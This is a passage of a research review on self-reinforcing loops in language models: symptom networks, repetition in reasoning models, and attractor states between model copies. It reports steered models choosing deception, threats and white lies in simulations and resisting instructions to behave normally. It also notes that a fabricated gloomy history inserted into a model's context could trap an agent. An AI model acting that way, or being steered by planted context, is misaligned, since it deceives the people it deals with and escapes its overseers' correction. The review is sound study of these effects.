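They then trained a small neural network for each unit to predict its next value from the units with arrows pointing to it. The strength of an arrow from unit q to unit u is the average effect of a small nudge:

AIE<sub>q→u</sub> ≈ (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [f<sub>u</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + εe<sub>q</sub>) − f<sub>u</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)] / ε

Here f<sub>u</sub> is the trained network for unit u, x<sub>i</sub> is one observed set of inputs, and εe<sub>q</sub> adds a small amount ε to unit q alone. AIE stands for average intervention effect. The intervention changes values in the fitted equations, not in the language model, so the AIE's accuracy depends on the graph's accuracy.

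In the first version, such equations explained on average 55% of the variance in activations held out from training. Lee and colleagues also ran the equations without the language model. Activity in the simulated units spread and persisted much as it had in the real ones, with a correlation of 0.59. So a network of twelve or fourteen numbers captures a fair part of what happens in the task.

The weak point is that the algorithm must assume no unmeasured variable influences the units, an assumption the paper itself calls strong. In this task, every influence passes through the text of the previous answers, and a dozen numbers cannot fully describe 29 answers. Suppose the answers have come to sound like a hopeless character. That character could make pessimism rise at one step and guilt at the next, and the algorithm might draw an arrow from pessimism to guilt although neither affects the other.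 A hidden common cause is also the rival explanation that the network theory has never quite ruled out in human data.

Steering is useful evidence because it shows that increasing one unit raises others. But steering toward guilt might first make the model take on the hopeless character, which then expresses the other symptoms. The first version also reports that units closer together in the graph were more strongly correlated and that steering the more central ones had larger effects. These checks are partly circular because the graph came from the same runs.

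Across the twelve models, larger models had denser graphs with stronger effects. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the structure emerges as models grow. But models in the same family share much of their training, so the twelve models provide fewer than twelve independent observations. Larger models are also better at keeping a long text coherent, which alone could increase the number of arrows in the graph.

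### Does it change what the model does?

An answer about guilt is only a description, so Lee and colleagues tested whether the units also affect decisions. They placed a steered model in two simulations with an unsteered one.

In the counselling simulation, the unsteered model played a person whose relationship or mental health problems ranged from negligible to severe. The person could be aggressive, depressive or approval-seeking. In each of five rounds, the steered model judged how serious the problem was and how well it could help. It then chose whether to help, apologise, avoid the subject, tell a white lie or criticise before writing its reply. Lee and colleagues compared 288 steered conversations with 288 unsteered ones.

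The second simulation was a two-player game. Each round, each player received two coconuts, exchanged messages with the other, and chose to invest, raid or do nothing. If both invested, each gained one coconut. If both raided, each lost two. If only one raided, the raider gained one and the other player lost one, or two if it had invested. Before acting, the steered model also rated its trust in the other player and chose a strategy from threats, deception, cooperation, self-blame and giving up.

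Lee and colleagues conclude from these simulations that active units produce dysfunctional behaviour as well as gloomy self-descriptions. This addresses a limitation of the first version, which relied mainly on activations. However, the results are ratios, which can make small changes look large. Because 0.01 is added to both groups to avoid dividing by zero, a behaviour that never occurs without steering and occurs in one of ten runs with it has a ratio of 11.

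The simulations also kept the steering on for every decision, so they show that a unit can influence behaviour during steering, but not whether the effect persists afterwards. Stopping the steering after the second round would test whether a counsellor who had become withdrawn remained so without it.

### Telling the model to behave normally

If symptoms support one another, several active symptoms should be harder to suppress than one. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models a set of earlier answers and then adding an instruction to behave normally. The instructions included a promise to reward normal answers and punish abnormal ones, the plain order "You should respond in a normal and neutral way", and a request to act like a normal AI.

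For the joint condition, the earlier answers came from steps 25 and 50 of the main task, when several symptoms were active. For the single condition, the researchers produced new answers by steering all 30 toward one symptom while suppressing the others. Total activation was similar in both conditions, so the joint answers contained a wider variety of symptoms but not more symptoms overall. There were 360 joint samples and 180 single ones.

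Instructions suppressed symptoms less when several were activated together than when one was activated alone, even with total activation matched. This is the paper's most distinctive result, because the simplest explanation, that a gloomier context produces a gloomier reply, predicts no difference in that case. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and showed only that instructions failed to suppress the symptoms completely once their average activity was high enough, which any strong habit could explain.

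But the two sets of answers also differ in how much of the text was steered. The single set consists entirely of steered text, whereas in the joint set the model wrote at least 26 of every 30 answers without steering, and all 30 when they came from step 50. Strong steering can make text repetitive or odd, and a model may find an odd history easier to abandon when told to be normal. Thirty answers with varied, connected complaints also make a more believable self-description than thirty variations on guilt. A fairer control would let answers about one symptom develop over 25 steps, as the joint answers did, while keeping the other symptoms out.

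All twelve models were given the same histories, which came from only three of them: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. At least nine models were therefore responding to answers that another model had written but that the prompt presented as their own. Their resistance cannot come from any trace of steering inside them, so the text alone is enough to produce it.

The test covers a single answer, so it can't show whether an instruction that leaves some gloom in the next reply would clear it within a few rounds. The instruction might do so, just as a treatment in the worked example that only partly reduced the symptoms could still bring recovery if it pushed the network past the boundary between its two basins.

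### How much of the result comes from the set-up?

No other group appears to have repeated the iterative task, so the main checks available are on its design and on related experiments. The task can be criticized because the researchers built the loop themselves by passing the model's answers back to it, although a chat does the same with every reply. But the context in this task consists almost entirely of the model's statements about its own character, while a chat about a spreadsheet contains very few such statements and the user keeps adding new material.

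Related work confirms that a model's own text can easily sustain a behavior after brief steering ends. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B at only the last token of a prompt. The model wrote "Sorry", and having that word in the context led it to continue with a refusal without further steering.

By contrast, steering a model's activations doesn't seem to quickly create a self-sustaining state inside the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes experiments that added a steering direction at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network. The experiments tested word tasks rather than symptoms, but they give no reason to look for Lee and colleagues' loop outside the text.

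The questions are a more serious problem because they cover guilt, risk, hostility and so on at every step, which gives each symptom a regular chance to appear. The unsteered runs show that the questions alone don't activate the units, but they may still be necessary for one symptom to spread to another. For example, a model whose context is full of pessimism might never mention self-harm unless it was asked about it.

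There is some evidence that questionnaires create order of this kind. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examined standard tests of personality and values. Models give similar answers to test items about the same trait, but when the researchers instead measured how likely the models were to generate different responses, those items varied almost as much as randomly grouped ones. The models may answer consistently because they recognise the wording of the test. Lee and colleagues' open questions about situations reduce this risk, but a step with 30 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a letter, would test for it better.

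The role a question gives the model also matters. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) treated several leading models as therapy clients and then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. Particular models kept returning to the same few themes when describing themselves, while Claude repeatedly declined to be a client. A model that refuses the role doesn't describe symptoms that could keep one another active.

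The remaining objection is that nobody steers a chatbot's activations in normal use. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about how often such loops begin. The objection applies less to whether they last, since the later steps and the resistance test run on ordinary text that a user could paste into a conversation. Lee and colleagues warn that someone who knew the causal graph could deliberately trap an AI agent in such a state. Steering requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who controls its context can insert a fabricated history of gloomy answers.

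*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes training the behaviour into the model as another way to begin, which avoids both steering and role-play prompts. But training changes the weights, so a symptom that persists afterwards could be a fixed trait that needs no loop to maintain it.

### Pattern matching, persona and coherence

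Lee and colleagues discuss three other explanations of their results: pattern matching, persona and semantic coherence. They argue that each is either compatible with their own account or fits the data less well. We should reach a different conclusion about each explanation.

Pattern matching means that the model reproduces combinations of symptoms from its training text. People who write about hopelessness often write about guilt as well, so a model trained on their writing will do the same. The claim that this is compatible with symptoms causing one another is convincing. The first version suggests that the links come from relations the model learned from language, but their origin doesn't settle whether they work as causes now, just as a person's fear of dogs is real even if they learned it from a film. Pattern matching does make the result less surprising, and it can explain the links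 without assuming a fault in the model. The model may have accurate knowledge of how symptoms are linked in people and be wrongly applying it to itself.

The persona account, in which steering makes the model play a troubled character with all the symptoms at once, is harder to dismiss. Symptoms would spread because a depressed character also feels guilty and hopeless, and they would persist because the previous answers keep describing that character. The persona would also be a hidden common cause, which the causal graph assumes does not exist. Lee and colleagues can reply that a persona has to consist of something, perhaps a set of features that activate one another through text. That reply makes the two accounts compatible, but it gives up the idea that the causal links between individual symptoms are the important part.

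Researchers can test persona accounts by looking inside the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models adopt historical characters and measured their internal representations of what is true. The models gave answers that fitted the characters' beliefs, but the representations hardly changed. The representations shifted much more under emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers could make the same measurement on the answers from step 50. If a model writes that all its efforts will fail but still represents that statement as false internally, it is probably role-playing.

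A reading from the symptom units cannot decide this, because a model needs a representation of guilt to write a guilty character as well.

Semantic coherence is the simplest of the three explanations. A language model tends to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so after 29 gloomy answers it tends to give another. This explains the persistence, much of the spread and the stronger effects in larger models. It can also explain the result of the resistance test, if varied complaints make a more coherent self-description than a single repeated one. It is consistent with the two clusters as well, since depressive statements fit better with one another than with manic ones.

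Coherence could plausibly produce a real feedback loop, and to that extent Lee and colleagues are right to call the explanations complementary. But it would apply equally to harmless content. To test this, researchers could steer a model toward a love of the sea for 25 steps, with questions about boats, weather, travel and food, and then stop. If enthusiasm for sailing spread to the other answers and lasted as long as the symptoms did, the loop would be a general property of models that read their own answers. If guilt and pessimism spread further or were harder to remove, the case for a symptom network would be much stronger. *CAPE* (2025), which tests models' personalities with the earlier conversation left in the context, offers measures of consistency over a series of answers that researchers could use for this comparison.

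## Why do models repeat the same text without end?

The simplest loop is a reply that repeats the same words, gloomy or not, until the software cuts it off. Researchers can count exact repetition, so they know more about what starts and sustains it than about loops of mood or theme.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation. The resulting text attributed the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name again and again. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made another more likely.

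These loops depend on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls this randomness. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely. Sampling from GPT-2's whole vocabulary produced incoherent text because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together had a sizeable probability. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

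### Each repetition makes the next more probable

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a rate of 0.02% in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a model on those articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability it gave each token. One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it leveled off.

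Repetition raised the probability of even random strings of words, though more weakly. For sentences that were probable to begin with, the probability levelled off at a high value after a few copies. This makes greedy decoding prone to repetition, since it tends to produce probable sentences. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

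When the probability of repeating each token is already close to 1, small increases make the repetition last much longer. If each token of a ten-token sentence has probability q, the chance that sampling produces another full copy is q<sup>10</sup>. That is 35% when q is 0.9, 90% when it is 0.99 and 99% when it is 0.999. The average number of further copies is about 0.5 when q is 0.9, nine or ten when it is 0.99 and about a hundred when it is 0.999.

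Models repeat themselves at least partly because of their training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output. When they kept models from attending to some of the repeated words during training, the loops became much rarer. But some copying is useful, since a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again.

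### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger size made looping less severe in ordinary chat models, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

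| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The criterion is strict to exclude harmless repetition, such as a formula that the model needed several times. A threshold of ten tokens repeated ten times would raise QwQ's rate to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless.

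Within a family, smaller models looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models are also students of QwQ-32B, meaning that they were trained on text QwQ wrote, a method called distillation. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% therefore suggests that the student learned some of those probabilities wrongly.

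Problem difficulty also had a large effect. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems because they often got stuck announcing the answer after solving a problem, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

Raising the temperature largely removed the loops. But the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, which suggests that something other than a lack of randomness was wrong.

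### A hard step next to an easy one

One of the contest problems asks about letters sorted into pairs. OpenThinker3 1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each pair go in alphabetical order and never left the loop. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher, at a temperature of 0.7. Only one of the student's continuations contained a useful new insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

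They call this risk aversion, and a short proof shows how ordinary training can produce it. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q<sub>0</sub> for the easy step and q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>n</sub> for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

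L = −p log q<sub>0</sub> − ((1 − p)/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>

where the probabilities must add up to 1. The minimum gives each step a probability equal to its weight in this sum, so q<sub>0</sub> = p and every hard step gets (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.70, so greedy decoding moves the teacher forward. The student gives the easy step 0.30 and each hard step 0.70/5 = 0.14, so greedy decoding chooses the easy step. If that step leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding chooses it again. Three hard steps would be enough to cause this, since each would get only 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35, so the student would take a hard step.

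To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network to navigate maps. In each map, the start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the network only has to copy the name of the start point, but choosing the right branch is hard because it requires tracing the paths through a scrambled list of connections.

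Under greedy decoding, the network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter and the right branch was easier to find, the loops almost disappeared.

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the easy step at the junction from 30% to 48%, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 90%. At 0.2, the student should therefore go back about nine times before it tries a branch; the trained network averaged about six. At a temperature of 1, the student tries a branch much sooner, but it still cannot tell which branch is right.

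Pipis and colleagues also trained a network on walks that sometimes tried a wrong branch, so that it learned to explore. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time. Its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. They conclude that temperature is a stopgap when learning errors are large.

### Small errors that persist

A model can also loop while doing real work. In another contest problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B made a mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with maps where no choice was hard. Each training walk followed one of the five branches, chosen at random, to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there.

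A perfect learner would give every branch a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same branches on each visit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, however small its lead, so the network visited the branch it favoured most almost 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its walks were also about as short as a perfect learner's, so randomness is a good remedy when the errors are this small.

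At least some of the repetition comes from a fixed preference for certain branches, not from the network seeing which branches it chose before. Its second-ranked prediction stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option and so leaves no record of it to copy. A small change to the training walks, which made already visited branches slightly less likely, stopped the network from revisiting any branch under greedy decoding.

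### Growing confidence

Repeated text can make a loop harder to leave, whatever started it. In both contest examples, the highest token probability rose toward 1 once the final loop had begun. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst because it strengthens loops that have other causes.

Very little training data is enough to make a network more likely to loop the more it has already looped. In the maps with a hard choice, the probability of going back normally stayed at about 0.3, however often the network had already done so. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples a walk that only looped, this probability climbed toward 1 as the visits added up. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34.

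They also tested whether the student's text could make its teacher, QwQ-32B, get stuck. When the teacher took over the student's work on the second contest problem at the first contradiction, it found the mistake and reached the right answer in all five greedy continuations. When it took over later, after the student had looped several times and was stuck on a list of sums, all five continuations got stuck. The confused text may have caused this, or the teacher may have found this step hard itself. A fairer test would give the teacher the same step after a clean version of the earlier work.

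### Attention heads and neurons

Models copy text partly through a well-known mechanism called the induction head. This is an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention within a layer) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its context, but two copies of a sentence also serve as an example of repetition, which makes a third copy more likely.

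Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, examined which attention heads take part in repetition. They gave Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of these openings led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then compared these loops with loops of the same text that they induced by giving the model that text twice.

Two heads contributed in both cases, and after natural openings they became fully active only once the text contained a couple of copies. In the natural loops, most heads pushed slightly toward repetition and none pushed strongly against it, whereas in the induced loops a few pushed against it more and more as copies accumulated. Pythia's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops but rose only gradually in the induced ones. Other parts of the model therefore seem to start a natural loop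 before induction heads sustain it by copying, and disabling a single head might not prevent the loop.

Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared activations before and after repetition began in four models and found neurons that became more active as it continued. According to a survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), those in the middle layers tend to detect the repetition, while those near the top make the model copy. These neurons often amplify signals from induction heads.

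### From repeated words to repeated rewrites

A model can also loop across several replies without repeating itself within any one of them. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two similar sets of wordings, even though there are many ways to reword a sentence. GPT-4o mini, for example, alternated between writing that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it acts "as a protection".

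The researchers measured this with

τ = 1 − average of d(T<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>i−2</sub>)

where T<sub>i</sub> is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. A τ of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, τ was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, the weakest case. A single paraphrase differed from its source by about 0.68 in a related test, so even 0.60 is a sign of considerable repetition.

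The model sees only the latest version, so induction heads can't copy the one from two rounds ago. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the two-step cycle to the task being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When the model has to reword B, A is therefore a highly probable output. When the researchers also showed it the previous version and required something different from both, it settled into a three-step cycle. Translating a text back and forth also produced two-step cycles, as did polishing one.

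The cycle persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, raised the temperature or rotated among four different models, so it isn't specific to one model. But it does depend on how the paraphrases are selected. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, and the cycle weakened when they chose one at random instead.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) shows that the instruction can affect whether repeated rewriting settles. Starting from one sentence about music, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote its own output 50 times. When the prompt asked for a slightly more natural sentence with the same meaning, the meaning drifted at first and settled after about 20 rounds. When the prompt asked for a summary followed by an abstract negation of its main idea, successive sentences had little in common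 and the text never settled.

Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls whether such a loop converges. The experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it shows that the prompt can affect convergence but doesn't rule out an effect of the model. Tacheny also saw no two-step cycles, perhaps because he compared meanings, while Wang and colleagues compared characters. If a loop alternated forever between two wordings with the same meaning, comparing meanings would show a single stable point.

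### How repetition does on the four tests

An ordinary opening or a hard step can start repetition, which may then continue until the model runs out of tokens, with no further input from the user. The repetition depends on the model's own output, since adding copies of a sentence raises the probability of another. The map experiments show that a fixed bias can also contribute, so not every repeated line is evidence of feedback.

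The evidence on whether loops survive disturbances is mixed. Sampling disturbs a loop at every token, and loops often survive this at low temperatures but not at high ones. In the paraphrase experiments, replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered τ only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. But these edits were made after every round, so they don't show whether the cycle would recover from a single disturbance. Researchers could test this directly by inserting one unrelated sentence into an established loop and checking whether the old text returns.

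Thousands of openings led Pythia into repetition, but the repeated sentence varied. If all repetition counts as one state, it therefore looks like an attractor with a wide basin, meaning that many starting points lead to it. The basin for any particular repeated sentence looks much smaller.

### One reply or many turns

No new input interrupts a loop within a single reply. At each step, the model could produce the token that ends the reply instead of the next token of the repeated text, but this becomes less likely as the model assigns more probability to the repetition. In a chat, the user adds new text after each reply, so a loop across turns has to continue despite that interruption each time.

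Speech models that listen and talk at the same time are an intermediate case. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, 40 recordings of human speech, most of them for an hour. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of runs and PersonaPlex in 90%, although the recordings couldn't react to the models and so couldn't encourage a loop. Inserting the word "purple" into a model's output made the model say it more often afterwards, and more insertions had a larger effect.

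Both models also ended up talking gibberish in every run. This had a different cause from the loop, although it looks like the loop's last stage. These models keep only the last few minutes in their cache, and the gibberish began some time after the first entry dropped out. It appeared even when the input was silent, and it disappeared in every test where Kim and colleagues kept the first entry.

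Loops across turns also don't need to repeat exact words. Gemini's repeated "I am a disgrace" both repeats a string and expresses despair, but a chat can become gloomier over many turns without repeating a sentence. Copying by induction heads explains such a chat less well, and software that counts repeated strings would miss it. New material from the user is still the main obstacle to this kind of loop, and there is much less new material when the other speaker is a copy of the same model.

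## Where do conversations between models settle?

Two copies of a language model have the same tendencies, which can build up as they talk to each other. The best-known result is the "spiritual bliss" pattern that Anthropic described in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's published account of how it tested the model. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them little more than an invitation such as "You have complete freedom".

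In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most had moved on to talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, strings of emojis or nearly blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one.

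The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with Claude planning a network of darknet nodes for an auditor who was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and ended with lines about a "gateless gate", a phrase from Zen Buddhism. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this and saw no other comparable state.

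Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the mantras, emojis and silence. Those last stages may therefore depend on software that keeps prompting the copies after they would have ended the conversation.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experiences. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked mainly about the conversation itself (50%), and Opus 4.6 most often about how the exchange was a performance (46%).

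The endings also changed. Capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, but disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead often ended by exchanging single emojis (66% and 57% of conversations). Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to end the conversation. In one, they wrote a sonnet together and promised each other the last word, but kept replying.

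The 32% for Opus 4.1 is hard to compare with the higher figures for Opus 4, because the two system cards sort conversations differently. Whether the bliss pattern has gone also depends on what counts as bliss. In one of Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Opus 4.5's replies shrank to phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here". Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on conversations between copies of a model.

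### Other model families

Conversations between other models settle differently. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that began with five open-ended prompts. Grok drifted into word salad, while GPT-5.2 designed procedures and frameworks. When prompted to talk about climbing, copies of GPT-5.2 offered each other training plans, then polished a sentence about why climbing grades differ between gyms, and ended up repeating "Grades are local."

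OLMo, an open model, had no single ending. Its developers have published versions from different stages of training, and the endings differed between them. After 6,000 steps of training on example replies, every conversation became a word-for-word loop. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies with one marked as better, the copies wrote varied text, including fantasy fiction. Late in the final stage, reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in lines such as "(Just being. Together.)". Five conversations per version is a small sample, but a serene ending is clearly not unique to Claude, and training can create or remove one.

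In *Mapping LLM Attractor States*, Bricknell (2026) gave 1,000 long conversations from a public chat collection to DeepSeek V3 and asked the model after each one which part of it was "most alive right now". The answers formed five clusters, one of them sensual, and a simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well (a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

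These clusters are weak evidence of attractors. DeepSeek answered only once per conversation, so the conversations had no time to settle. About a fifth of the chats were close to pornographic, which accounts for the sensual cluster. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no sensual cluster. One commenter suggested asking a very different question to see whether the same clusters appeared, which would show how much they depend on the wording.

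### How separate are the endpoints?

Ko and Geiping's debates, on issues such as free college or the death penalty, allow a more exact measurement. They treated the final reply, a point in a space of 384 dimensions, as the endpoint. To measure how far a model's endpoints lie from those of other models, they defined a basin separation score:

S(A) = min<sub>B</sub> d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, and the minimum selects the nearest other model. The table also shows how the spread of a model's replies across topics changed from the first turn to the last, and how far the model moved toward its partner when paired with a different model.

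| Model | Separation score | Final spread ÷ initial spread | Pull toward partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (10 turns) | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

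Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as separation, but the score can't fall below 1. The distance in the numerator always splits into two parts,

d²(A, B) = W(A) + D(A, B)

where D(A, B) is the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre. The score is therefore 1 + D/W. Two models whose endpoints were scattered in the same way around the same centre would score 2, and half the models in the table score less than that. For those four, the endpoints of the nearest rival, Gemini Flash, are on average closer to the model's centre than its own endpoints are. Their regions could still be distinct, because in 384 dimensions a widely scattered group can leave its centre almost empty.

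A second measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each endpoint is to its own group and to the nearest other group. On a two-dimensional map of the endpoints, the score was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped them by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. Random groupings almost never reached 0.07, so the endpoints do cluster by model, but only weakly.

An attractor should also draw different starting points together, but the spread across topics shrank for three of the eight models and grew for the other five. The shared starting region is also weaker evidence than it looks. Six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, probably because that turn is the scripted opening and not a reply. If so, the models start together by design, and some of the later separation could come from style differences already present in their first replies.

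The separation did survive neutral roles and repeated runs, and a different method of converting text to numbers preserved the broad pattern.

Agreement with the previous message, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones. By the end, about half of what GPT-4o mini wrote was social filler such as thanks, up from under 2%. Comments on the conversation itself rose from 7% to 48% of Claude Haiku's arguments. Anthropic found the same preoccupation in Haiku with a different prompt and no debate, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the debate setup.

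### When the partners differ

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. If s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the endpoints of A and B in self-play on the same topic, and m is A's endpoint when it debates B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s<sub>A</sub>) · (s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>) / |s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>|²

A value of 0 means that A made no progress toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it went the whole way along the line between them.

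Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27. It pulled four of its five partners clearly more than they pulled it, and was about even with the fifth, Qwen. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini. Gemini Flash had the most tightly grouped endpoints in self-play yet moved more than halfway toward its partners, so a model that reliably ends in one place in self-play can still be easily moved by a partner.

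Chance can inflate these values. If two models had the same centre and the same random spread in all 384 dimensions, the formula would give an α of about 0.5 for both, even if neither influenced the other. Grok's results look partly like this, with an α of 0.52 but endpoints at most 12% closer to any partner's than in self-play. Calculating α for a second run of ordinary self-play would show how much to subtract.

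Some of the influence is real, because the partners' behaviour changed too. Models commented on the conversation itself about 15 percentage points more when paired with Haiku than when paired with their own copies. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku questioned whether the two models had tested their agreement or merely reinforced it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this "critical metacognitive insight" and began commenting on the discussion in the same way.

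### Small biases that add up

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) explains bliss as the build-up of a tiny bias. He compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce the same picture again and again. After many copies, the people in the picture turn into grotesque caricatures of Black people, which he attributes to a slight bias toward diversity that is almost invisible in any one copy. He suggests that Claude learned to be friendly, open-minded and curious, and so plays a character who is "kind of a hippie". The character's spiritual leaning doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds up when two copies of Claude keep responding to each other.

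A simple equation shows how strong this effect could be. Let x be how spiritual the latest reply is, r the fraction of that tone that carries over to the next reply, and b the small push that the model adds each time:

x' = rx + b

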